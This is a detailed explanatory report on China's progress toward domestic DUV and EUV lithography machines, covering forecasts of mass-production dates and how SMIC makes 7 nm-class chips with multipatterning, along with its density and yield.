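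Outside estimates put the technology 15 to 20 years behind ASML's. The Financial Times compared the scanner to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008 or 2009, and AI Futures Project matches it to ASML's machines of 2007. The bank UBS puts Chinese lithography at ASML's level of around 2004, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004. These estimates all rely on secondhand descriptions, since nobody has published measurements of the Chinese machine.

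In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two unnamed people who said that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The next day, Reuters cited one unnamed source who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group and said it had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

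Public records support part of this account. The Straits Times reported that Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and belongs to two state-owned shareholders. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The records do not confirm that Aishengna makes scanners. The company has no website and did not respond to questions.

Reports disagree about how many machines there are. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in late July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. In September, sources told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 DUV machines by the end of the year. Aishengna reportedly absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, so the two figures probably overlap. The figure of 12 may also include prototypes or dry machines.

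Five machines would be about 4 percent of the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML delivers in a typical year, 12 would be 9 percent, and the 20 planned for 2027 would be 15 percent. The gap in capacity is probably wider, because the Chinese machines are unlikely to match ASML's throughput. Neither company has shown a machine in public or released figures for throughput or overlay. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that making a handful of scanners is very different from making ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of production runs.

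TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that SMIC and Huawei are testing the Yuliangsheng machine on relatively simple chips while engineers refine it. According to Techzine, SMIC is also combining the machine with multipatterning to make 7 nm-level chips. SMIC still relies on ASML machines for commercial production, which depends on yield and speed, even if the trials produce some working chips.

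The immersion scanners also depend on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and delays there have limited production in 2026 to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Sources told the Financial Times that the projection lenses come from Zeiss in Germany, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the secondhand market, which could supply enough for a few prototypes but hardly for a production line. Light sources are another weakness, because Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for them.

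This may be consistent with SMEE's claim that 90 percent of its key components are Chinese. SMEE was describing its own scanners, and 90 percent of the components, by count, can be Chinese even if the lens and the laser are imported.

Huawei is funding Chinese replacements through its investment arm, which has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a maker of precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources and has supplied SMEE's older scanners. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei also persuades chipmakers to test the machines, and that a Bernstein analyst described its part in the DUV effort as project management. The testing may be as important as the money, since scanners need trial runs in a real factory as much as other tools do.

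### Why EUV is so much harder

No ordinary laser produces strong light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine makes it from tin. A nozzle releases droplets of molten tin, and a laser hits tens of thousands of them every second. Each hit turns the metal into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. At more than 200,000 °C, the tin gives off much of its light near 13.5 nm, and a curved mirror collects that light. According to SemiAnalysis, ASML uses carbon dioxide lasers, which it developed with the German company Trumpf.

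Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses in a DUV scanner. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick, and reflects at best about 70 percent of the light. After 11 reflections, a typical number between the plasma and the wafer, only about 2 percent of the light is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), so the source has to be very powerful.

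The mirrors must also be extraordinarily smooth. The share of light that a slightly rough mirror scatters is roughly

(4π × roughness / wavelength)²

A mirror with a roughness of 0.1 nm, less than the width of an atom, scatters about 0.9 percent of light at the 13.5 nm wavelength that EUV machines use. A roughness of 0.5 nm scatters about a fifth, and the losses repeat at every mirror. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* calls the projection mirror in ASML's machines the smoothest surface humans have ever made. Zeiss needs months to make and align a set of mirrors. The Changchun Institute of Optics leads China's work on alternatives, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

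### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters published Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, an investigation of a secret EUV project in Shenzhen. According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when the investigation was published. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that it had yet to expose a wafer.

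The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the participating companies and research institutes. According to *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (Abdullahi, 2025), state media have named Ding Xuexiang, head of the Communist Party's science and technology commission, as the overseer of the wider drive for chip self-sufficiency. Engineers in Shenzhen reportedly work under false names, and Huawei keeps its teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing.

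The team cannot order EUV parts from ASML's suppliers, so it takes parts from older ASML machines and buys others secondhand, often through intermediaries. It also uses parts from Nikon and Canon scanners, some of which turn up at online auctions. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to rebuild them, and they earn bonuses when they succeed. The engineers could not reproduce ASML's compact design, so they built a much larger machine to get more power, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

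Most later accounts of the prototype repeat the Reuters investigation, so they are not independent evidence. Asia Times noted that Global Times, a newspaper close to the Communist Party, criticized Reuters' reliance on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory exists. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). He gave no timetable and did not confirm the details of the Shenzhen machine.

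The prototype's importance depends on how much work remains after producing EUV light. Van Gerven (2025) argues in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?* that "prototype scanner" is a generous name for a factory-sized machine that emits EUV light. That seems fair, because the mirrors, moving stages and exposure control still have to work together. AI Futures Project compares the machine to the demonstration tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, but ASML's tools did not rely on parts salvaged from a competitor. However, the Chinese engineers already know which approach works, whereas ASML had to try several.

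Earlier rumors are less reliable. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan and would begin trial production that year, but no primary source confirmed this.

### Chinese EUV light sources

Several Chinese groups have presented EUV light sources more openly, but none has shown a connection to the Shenzhen prototype. The most important figures are output power and conversion efficiency, which is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light.

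| Developer | Method | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team, Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics | Solid-state laser hits tin | 3.42% conversion efficiency | Research paper, 2025 |
| Zhao Yongpeng's team, Harbin Institute of Technology | Laser vaporizes tin, electric discharge heats it | About 100 W | Chinese media reports |
| Langdao Silex, a startup | Laser hits tin | Just over 15 W, at over 2% efficiency | Company statement, October 2026 |
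| ASML | Carbon dioxide laser hits tin | Close to 600 W | Commercial machines |

Lin worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. His team's result slightly exceeds the 3.2 percent that a Dutch research center reached in a comparable experiment in 2019, according to Asia Times. Commercial use requires about 5.5 percent, and the team calculates that its method could eventually reach 6 percent. Solid-state lasers are attractive because Chinese industry already makes many of them and they avoid patents on carbon dioxide systems.

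The power of an EUV source also depends on the laser's pulse energy and how often it fires. Lin's laser has a maximum pulse energy of 0.6 joules, which at 3.42 percent efficiency would yield about 0.02 joules of EUV light. That would give 0.2 W at ten pulses a second and about 1,000 W at 50,000. The hard part is firing a laser of this strength that often, hitting a fresh droplet each time and keeping tin debris off the collecting mirror.

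The Harbin source has more power, but the method is difficult to scale up, so companies mostly use such sources to inspect masks and test resists. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes the Harbin source as 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power of current sources. The figures in the table give a gap of only about sixfold. The difference might arise because power is higher at the plasma than at the scanner's optics. Only one scanner with a discharge source was ever delivered in the West, to the Belgian research center imec in 2011.

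Langdao Silex, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed its EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai. The company says 90 percent of the components are Chinese and the source can run for 100 hours without a break, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). The specifications are at least consistent with one another, since a 1,000 W laser at 2 percent efficiency would produce 20 W of light, some of which is always lost on the way out.

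ASML was already using 250 W sources in 2018. A resist needs a certain dose of light, so a 15 W source would take about 40 times as long as a 600 W source to expose the same wafer. That would make production impractically slow, since TSMC's 3 nm process needs 20 to 25 EUV exposures per wafer, by SemiAnalysis's count. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) names output power and long-term stability as the main remaining challenges.

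### Other routes

Tsinghua University is also working on a light source that needs no tin. Electrons in a ring-shaped accelerator give off light when magnets bend their path. Normally each electron emits light independently, so a thousand electrons produce a thousand times as much light as one. If the electrons travel in slices much thinner than the light's wavelength, their light waves reinforce each other, and the power grows with the square of the number of electrons. The technique, called steady-state microbunching (SSMB), uses a laser to form these slices and is meant to keep them intact as they circle the ring.

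SSMB could in principle provide very high average power. The Tsinghua group has worked on it since 2017 and was still doing proof-of-principle experiments in September 2025, according to *Steady state microbunching high power light source* (Pan, 2025). A full source would need a ring 100 to 150 meters in circumference. The project has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. The ring would replace only the light source, so China would still need the mirrors and the rest of the scanner.

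Electron-beam lithography draws the pattern directly with a beam of electrons, so it needs neither a light source nor a mask. The city government of Hangzhou announced such a machine, called Xizhi, and officials claimed a precision of 0.6 nm and lines 8 nm wide, finer than a standard EUV scanner prints in one exposure. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that the machine is slow because the beam draws the pattern point by point. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ spots of 8 by 8 nm. A single beam that covered 100 million spots a second would need about four months for one layer, compared with 11 seconds on ASML's fastest immersion scanners. The machine is useful for research and for making photomasks, because a factory has to draw each mask only once and can then use it to print thousands of wafers.

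## When could Chinese lithography machines enter mass production?

In the most detailed public forecast, Chinese immersion DUV machines reach large-scale commercial use at 7 nm between 2032 and 2038, and Chinese EUV machines reach it at 5 nm between 2037 and 2044. Several other forecasts give much earlier dates, but most are for easier goals, such as building a single working machine.

### Four milestones that headlines confuse

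A new lithography machine first has to produce light, then print a working chip. Its developer often delivers machines to a customer's factory before they have printed a working chip, because the factory does much of the testing. The last milestone is large-scale commercial use, when factories run many of these machines around the clock and sell the chips.

The first and last of these milestones can be almost two decades apart. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The Shenzhen EUV prototype has reached only the first milestone, and China's immersion scanners have reportedly reached the third.

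"Mass production" can mean building many scanners or using them to make many chips. The Information used the phrase in July 2026 for a company that planned to build about five machines that year. Tom's Hardware called the same news low-volume production, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described a step towards "limited commercial deployment". The term causes more confusion for EUV. *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (The Star, 2026) reported that China hoped to begin mass production by 2028, but Reuters's sources gave 2028 as the date for the first working chips from the prototype.

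### How the June 2026 forecast works

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its forecast in June 2026 together with the publication The Substrate. It separately estimates when Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV machines for 5 nm and below will be in large-scale commercial use. Both estimates start from a base rate, meaning roughly how long similar efforts took in the past. ASML has 98.7 percent of the immersion market and is the only company that makes EUV machines, so the base rate essentially comes from ASML's history.

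The forecasters use two methods. The industry-level method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to go from its first serious work on a technology to commercial production, and adds it to the year China started. The product-level method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there.

| Machine | Method | Precedent | Chinese starting year | Result |
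|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry, lower bound | 1988 to 2018, 30 years | 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry, upper bound | 1991 to 2018, 27 years | 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Product, lower bound | 2007 to 2015, 8 years | 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Product, upper bound | 2007 to 2018, 11 years | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry, lower bound | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2015 | 2038 |
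| EUV, 5 nm | Industry, upper bound | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Product, lower bound | 2008 to 2020, 12 years | 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Product, upper bound | 2006 to 2020, 14 years | 2025 | 2039 |

For immersion lithography, the industry-level precedent ends in 2018, when TSMC began commercial 7 nm production. It starts either with Nikon's first DUV research tool in 1988, which is matched to SMEE's founding in 2002, or with ASML's first KrF scanner in 1991, which is matched to SMEE's first KrF scanner in 2011. The product-level method treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, eight years after those machines, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years later.

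One way to estimate China's EUV timeline is to compare its industry's progress with the earlier development of EUV, from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. The start of China's effort could be dated to 2015, when Made in China 2025 set EUV as a goal, or to around 2021, when Huawei took a central role. Another way is to compare the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008.

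AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each range as its median, which is about 2035 for immersion by either method, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV, depending on the method. The ranges only show how the answer changes with a few choices of date, so they are not confidence intervals.

Some of those choices greatly affect the estimate. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was at the level of the NXT:1950i, as the Financial Times suggested, the product-level range for immersion becomes 2031 to 2034. If it was closer to ASML's 2004 machines, the range is 2036 to 2039.

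The industry-level method probably overestimates how long immersion needs to take. Between 1988 and 2018, the industry went through many process nodes, and each had to pay for itself before the next one. A country that aims straight at 7 nm can skip some of those steps. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML's machines, so a Chinese scanner would be used in a process that already works, whereas TSMC had to develop one.

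But a base rate taken only from ASML is also too optimistic for a more basic reason, because it leaves out the possibility that a project never reaches commercial production. ASML is the only company that has ever finished an EUV machine for commercial production, as VerWey (2024) describes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Nikon and Canon tried and failed.

### What could make China faster than ASML

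Chinese engineers can skip some approaches that ASML tried and abandoned. For example, ASML first tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source and later switched to tin, so a newcomer can start with tin. Decades of published research describe the rest of the approach, but polishing the mirrors is still just as difficult.

Former ASML employees bring knowledge that nobody has published. People familiar with the Shenzhen prototype told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without them. China began aggressively recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). When CSET surveyed seven industry experts in 2021, they rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking tools, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines for inspection combined.

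Espionage may also help China. AI Futures Project says China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and doubts that ASML could withstand a determined state effort. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. Court documents show that he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support.

State money changes suppliers' incentives. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before investing in EUV parts, and for years they could not be sure the technology would pay off. The Chinese government wants the parts even without a business case. Chinese suppliers may also have a larger market, since AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, while ASML's early EUV customers bought tens.

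AI-assisted research is probably the hardest factor to estimate. Coding agents can already help write the millions of lines of code that EUV machines run on. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. ASML had nothing comparable in the 2010s, so the base rates don't reflect these tools. But engineers still have to make mirrors, run lasers for thousands of hours and expose wafers, and better software only partly shortens that work. ASML can also use AI, so China could get its first commercial machine sooner without narrowing ASML's lead.

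### What could make China slower

China's component suppliers are weaker than ASML's were. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers led the world before work on EUV machines began, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of universities and state research programs. One poor component can delay a whole machine. Even if the machine works, materials are a problem. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), and a Chinese scanner that uses Japanese resist remains vulnerable to export controls.

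Factory testing has barely begun. ASML developed EUV so closely with TSMC that the TSMC director responsible called the two companies "one team". Chinese chipmakers have far less reason to work this closely with Chinese toolmakers while they can still use ASML's machines. They are also less experienced and much smaller. SMIC's revenue was $8 billion in 2024, while TSMC's was $122 billion in 2025. When a wafer fails, SMIC's engineers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused the failure, and low yields leave them with fewer good wafers for testing. Export controls on advanced etching, deposition and inspection tools make it harder still to test an EUV machine at 5 nm.

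These obstacles seem more serious for EUV than for immersion. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so its engineers can take some apart and its factories know how to run them. They have no such experience with EUV.

### Did the July 2026 news refute the forecast?

About a month after the forecast appeared, news broke that a Shanghai company was manufacturing immersion scanners. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for the forecasters. Investors were also surprised. ASML's shares fell by more than 8 percent before closing 5.8 percent lower, according to Liu's *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026).

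However, AI Futures Project had already allowed for something like this in its forecast. It knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and expected the machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i from 2009. After that model, ASML took six years to ship a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took nine to start 7 nm production. Adding those intervals to 2027 gives 2033 to 2036, which is the product-level range. If the 2026 machines already match the NXT:1950i, the range becomes 2032 to 2035.

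Tom's Hardware reported that the first Chinese machines are also meant for validation, not volume production. ASML's finance chief said in July that the company would raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30 percent in 2027 and might do so again in 2028, according to ChinaTechNews. That would increase capacity from about 130 machines a year to roughly 170 and then 220. Twenty Chinese machines in 2027 would equal about 12 percent of ASML's immersion capacity that year.

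The news shows that China can go from testing a prototype to a small production run in about a year, which is quick. But it is little help in predicting when those scanners could make 7 nm chips in large numbers.

### How other forecasts compare

The bank UBS published estimates in September 2026, which appear in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) and TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, gave his own in a March 2026 podcast interview. Two forecasting platforms have also asked the public for forecasts. RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), and Metaculus asked *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography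 equipment domestically?* (2023).

| Source | Date of estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Late 2024 | Chinese immersion machine, not a prototype, that handles at least 140 wafers an hour | 37% before 2026 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Volume production anywhere on a Chinese immersion machine | 80% before 2028 |
| Patel | March 2026 | DUV machines made entirely in China | By 2030, "for sure" |
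| UBS, in TrendForce | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion machines | In 2 to 5 years (2028 to 2031) |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | "Fully functional" Chinese EUV machine | Median of June 2027 |
| Chinese government's goal, in Reuters | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
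| Patel | March 2026 | Chinese EUV machines that work, but not in large numbers | By 2030 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Late 2024 | Chinese EUV machine, not a prototype, that handles at least 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Volume production with EUV in a Chinese factory, whoever made the machine | 90% before 2033 |
| UBS, in TNW | September 2026 | Viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Not within a decade |

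The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. The reported UBS estimate for immersion machines doesn't specify a process node, so machines that make only 28 nm chips might count. Neither forecaster expects commercial EUV machines before the second half of the 2030s. UBS based its comparison with ASML in 2004 on patents for light sources and lasers. ASML began mass-producing EUV machines about 15 years later, and the same interval from 2026 would end around 2041. However, laser patents reveal little about mirrors, and the Shenzhen prototype is weakest in its optics.

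Patel's estimate for EUV also fits the later dates. He argues that a working machine still has to go through "production hell", and that ASML needed another five to seven years to reach mass production. If Chinese EUV machines work in 2030, the same delay would put commercial use at around 2035 to 2037. His guess that China might make about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030 is much weaker evidence, because he called it "a shot in the dark" and DUV includes simpler machines that print without water.

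The crowd forecasts deserve less weight. RAND's participants gave China a 37 percent chance of having an immersion machine by the forecast's deadline, but it had only test machines at the end of 2025. One miss at those odds is weak evidence that the crowd was wrong. But the same platform gave EUV a 45 percent chance before 2030, and since then China has only produced EUV light. RAND later found a panel of experts slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to a summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). The Metaculus median for EUV looks early partly because a single prototype might count as "fully functional".

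China's official targets have a mixed record. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for Chinese companies to supply half of 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and for China to produce immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. SMEE never came close to the first goal. China met the second about a year and a half late, if the small production run of 2026 counts.

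Chinese immersion scanners will likely make some chips for sale before 2030, probably at 28 nm or older nodes. They will likely make 7 nm chips in volume in the first half of the 2030s, which fits the goal Chinese industry leaders set in March 2026 of running a trial 7 nm line by 2030. The Shenzhen EUV prototype could plausibly print a working chip around 2030, but to reach commercial EUV production before 2035, China would have to move much faster than ASML did, most likely through rapid advances in AI-assisted engineering.

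### What would settle the matter

AI Futures Project advises readers to pay little attention to announcements about single machines and to watch whether chipmakers use them. The most informative observations would be:

- **Published results from a factory.** Tom's Hardware considers throughput and yield figures from SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT the main test of the immersion program.
- **Deliveries and repeat orders.** Close to 20 machines in 2027 would show that the supply of parts has improved. Further orders from factories that have tried the first machines would be even better evidence, especially if those factories could still buy from ASML.
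- **Chinese lenses and lasers.** Output cannot grow reliably while the scanners depend on imported or secondhand parts.
- **7 nm chips for sale.** If SMIC makes them in volume on Chinese scanners before 2032, the base-rate forecast was too slow. If it still can't by 2038, the forecast was too optimistic.
- **A wafer exposed in Shenzhen.** The government's 2028 goal requires working chips, so the prototype would have to print its first patterns well before then.
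- **A durable EUV light source.** Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress if its source is powerful and reliable and causes little contamination.
- **A second EUV machine without ASML parts.** China can build one prototype from salvaged components, but it can't equip factories that way.

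## How does China make advanced chips without EUV machines?

SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with immersion DUV scanners from ASML. A factory with EUV machines could print a dense layer in one exposure, but SMIC uses several exposures and many rounds of deposition and etching. TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so the method is well proven. But the extra steps add cost, time and defects, and these problems get worse as chips get denser.

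### How multipatterning works

An immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch (twice the half-pitch) of about 78 nm. The tightest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Self-aligned double patterning halves the printed pitch by turning the two sides of each line into new lines:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm, and an etcher carves them into a temporary layer. These are the core lines.
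2. A deposition tool coats the tops, the sides and the gaps with an even film about 20 nm thick.
3. An etcher that cuts straight down clears the film from the tops and the gaps. A thin wall, or spacer, remains on each side of every core line.
4. Another etch removes the core lines but leaves the spacers. There are now two spacers for each core line, so the pitch is 40 nm.
5. A last etch transfers this pattern into the layer below.

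Self-aligned quadruple patterning uses the spacers as new core lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, producing four lines for each printed one. The scanner still exposes the lines only once, and imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes one such process.

SMIC seems to use both double and quadruple patterning. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined a cross-section of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor under an electron microscope. Its fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through the transistors, have a pitch of about 32 nm, which fits quadruple patterning from core lines printed at a 128 nm pitch. The tightest wiring layer also appears to use quadruple patterning. The next two layers, with pitches of 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning but close to its limit. A 38 nm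 pitch requires core lines at a 76 nm pitch, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives the machine's resolution as a half-pitch of 38 nm, which is equivalent to a 76 nm pitch.

Spacers only produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs short segments, so the factory has to cut the lines. Each set of cuts needs its own mask and exposure, and cuts that lie close together have to go on separate masks. A cut must also break one line without damaging neighbors a few dozen nanometers away. A layer-by-layer analysis on the industry forum SemiWiki estimates that SMIC's tightest wiring layer takes one exposure for the lines and three or four for the cuts. TSMC reported in 2019 that a non-EUV version of its 5 nm wiring needed five exposures for one layer, and according to the forum analysis, the cuts in TSMC's published image were badly shaped.

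### What the extra steps cost

ASML once counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm process with immersion machines and nine with EUV alone, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. ASML was trying to sell EUV machines, so its count may favor them. James cites a narrower comparison of only the spacer-based masks up to the second metal layer, with about 19 for SMIC's 7 nm process and about 10 for TSMC's first process with some EUV layers.

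*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) estimates that making 5 nm chips without EUV raises lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Since lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, the whole wafer costs just under 20 percent more. A company with state support can afford this, but the estimate excludes the cost of chips that fail.

The extra steps also slow production, because each exposure adds another round of processing and inspection. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* concluded that 7 nm production without EUV is perfectly feasible, but with longer cycle times and probably lower yields. Longer cycle times also slow improvements to the process, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has worked.

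Some of the defects come from misalignment between exposures, but others arise even when the alignment is perfect. In double patterning, every other gap between spacers is as wide as the core line that was removed, and the rest are as wide as the space left between two coated core lines. If the core lines come out 2 nm too wide, gaps that should all measure 20 nm alternate between 22 and 18 nm. Engineers call this pitch walk, and quadruple patterning adds a second chance for it to occur. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner measured wires that alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm in width, in trenches that were visibly narrower at the bottom than at the top.

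### SMIC's processes

Huawei's Kirin 9000S, from 2023, uses SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2. The Kirin 9030, from late 2025, uses its successor, N+3. Teardown analysts assess such processes by measuring the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighboring transistor gates, and the size of a standard cell, a small ready-made block of transistors that designers use to build circuits.

| Process | Example | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
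|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000S | 252 nm | 63 nm | About 93, scaled from cell size |
| TSMC N6 | MediaTek Helio G99 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (projection) | None yet | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin | – | – | 224 |

SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV, and half as dense as TSMC's N3P. SMIC reached this density partly by placing wires closer together and partly by changing the layout. For example, it places the electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it. It also uses only two fins per transistor, which saves space but reduces the current.

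Transistor density does not guarantee performance. Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster than the Kirin 9030's main core on integer calculations while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, according to Ahmad and Wagner. They attribute the gap partly to SMIC's older process and partly to Huawei's core design. Still, a less efficient process is a handicap for AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts.

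The N+4 figures are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could achieve, not a published plan. SMIC would have to shrink the cells by about a fifth and move at least one more wiring layer to quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to use N+4. N+5, the next process, could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimeter, but SMIC would need to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, which raises density without finer lines.

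*SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* (Chen) offers some evidence that SMIC may not be aiming for the tightest possible pitches. One of the company's patent applications combines quadruple patterning with separate exposures in a way that seems to favor looser pitches and give designers more freedom.

Sources disagree about whether N+3 is a 7 nm or a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as an evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7 nm, while SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* puts it at about 6 nm. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected N+3 to be a 5 nm process with over 130 million transistors per square millimeter, but its actual density is about 13 percent below that figure.

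Little depends on the label. Density determines how much circuitry fits on a wafer, and yield determines how much of it SMIC can sell.

### Yield

SMIC does not publish its yields, but they can be roughly estimated from its defect density using the formula yield = e^(−defect density × area). Patel and colleagues heard in 2023 that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, and put TSMC's N5 and N6 processes at about half that. Epoch AI's illustrative example of a phone chip with a 70 percent yield implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter, which may not be far off for a process as new and complex as N+3.

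| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² phone chip | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 91% | 76% | 63% |
| 0.14 | 83% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% |

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm² or 80 dies of 665 mm². At 0.26 defects per square centimeter, about 50 of the smaller dies would work but only 14 of the larger ones. With two dies per chip, one wafer would supply 25 chips with small dies or 7 with large ones. Using the smaller dies would more than double the total area of working silicon, which is probably why Huawei accepted them in 2026.

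The table also shows why SMIC may gain more from reducing defects than from moving to a new process. With 400 mm² dies and 0.26 defects per square centimeter, N+3 yields about 40 million working transistors per square millimeter of wafer. N+4 would yield 49 million at the same defect rate. Cutting the defect rate to 0.14 on N+3 would yield 65 million.

Low yield also adds more to the cost than the extra lithography does. If a wafer costs 20 percent more than a competitor's and only 35 percent of its dies work, compared with 76 percent of the competitor's, each working die costs about 2.6 times as much.

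Real yields can be higher than the formula's estimate, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. They can also be lower, because some dies without any visible defect run too slowly or use too much power.

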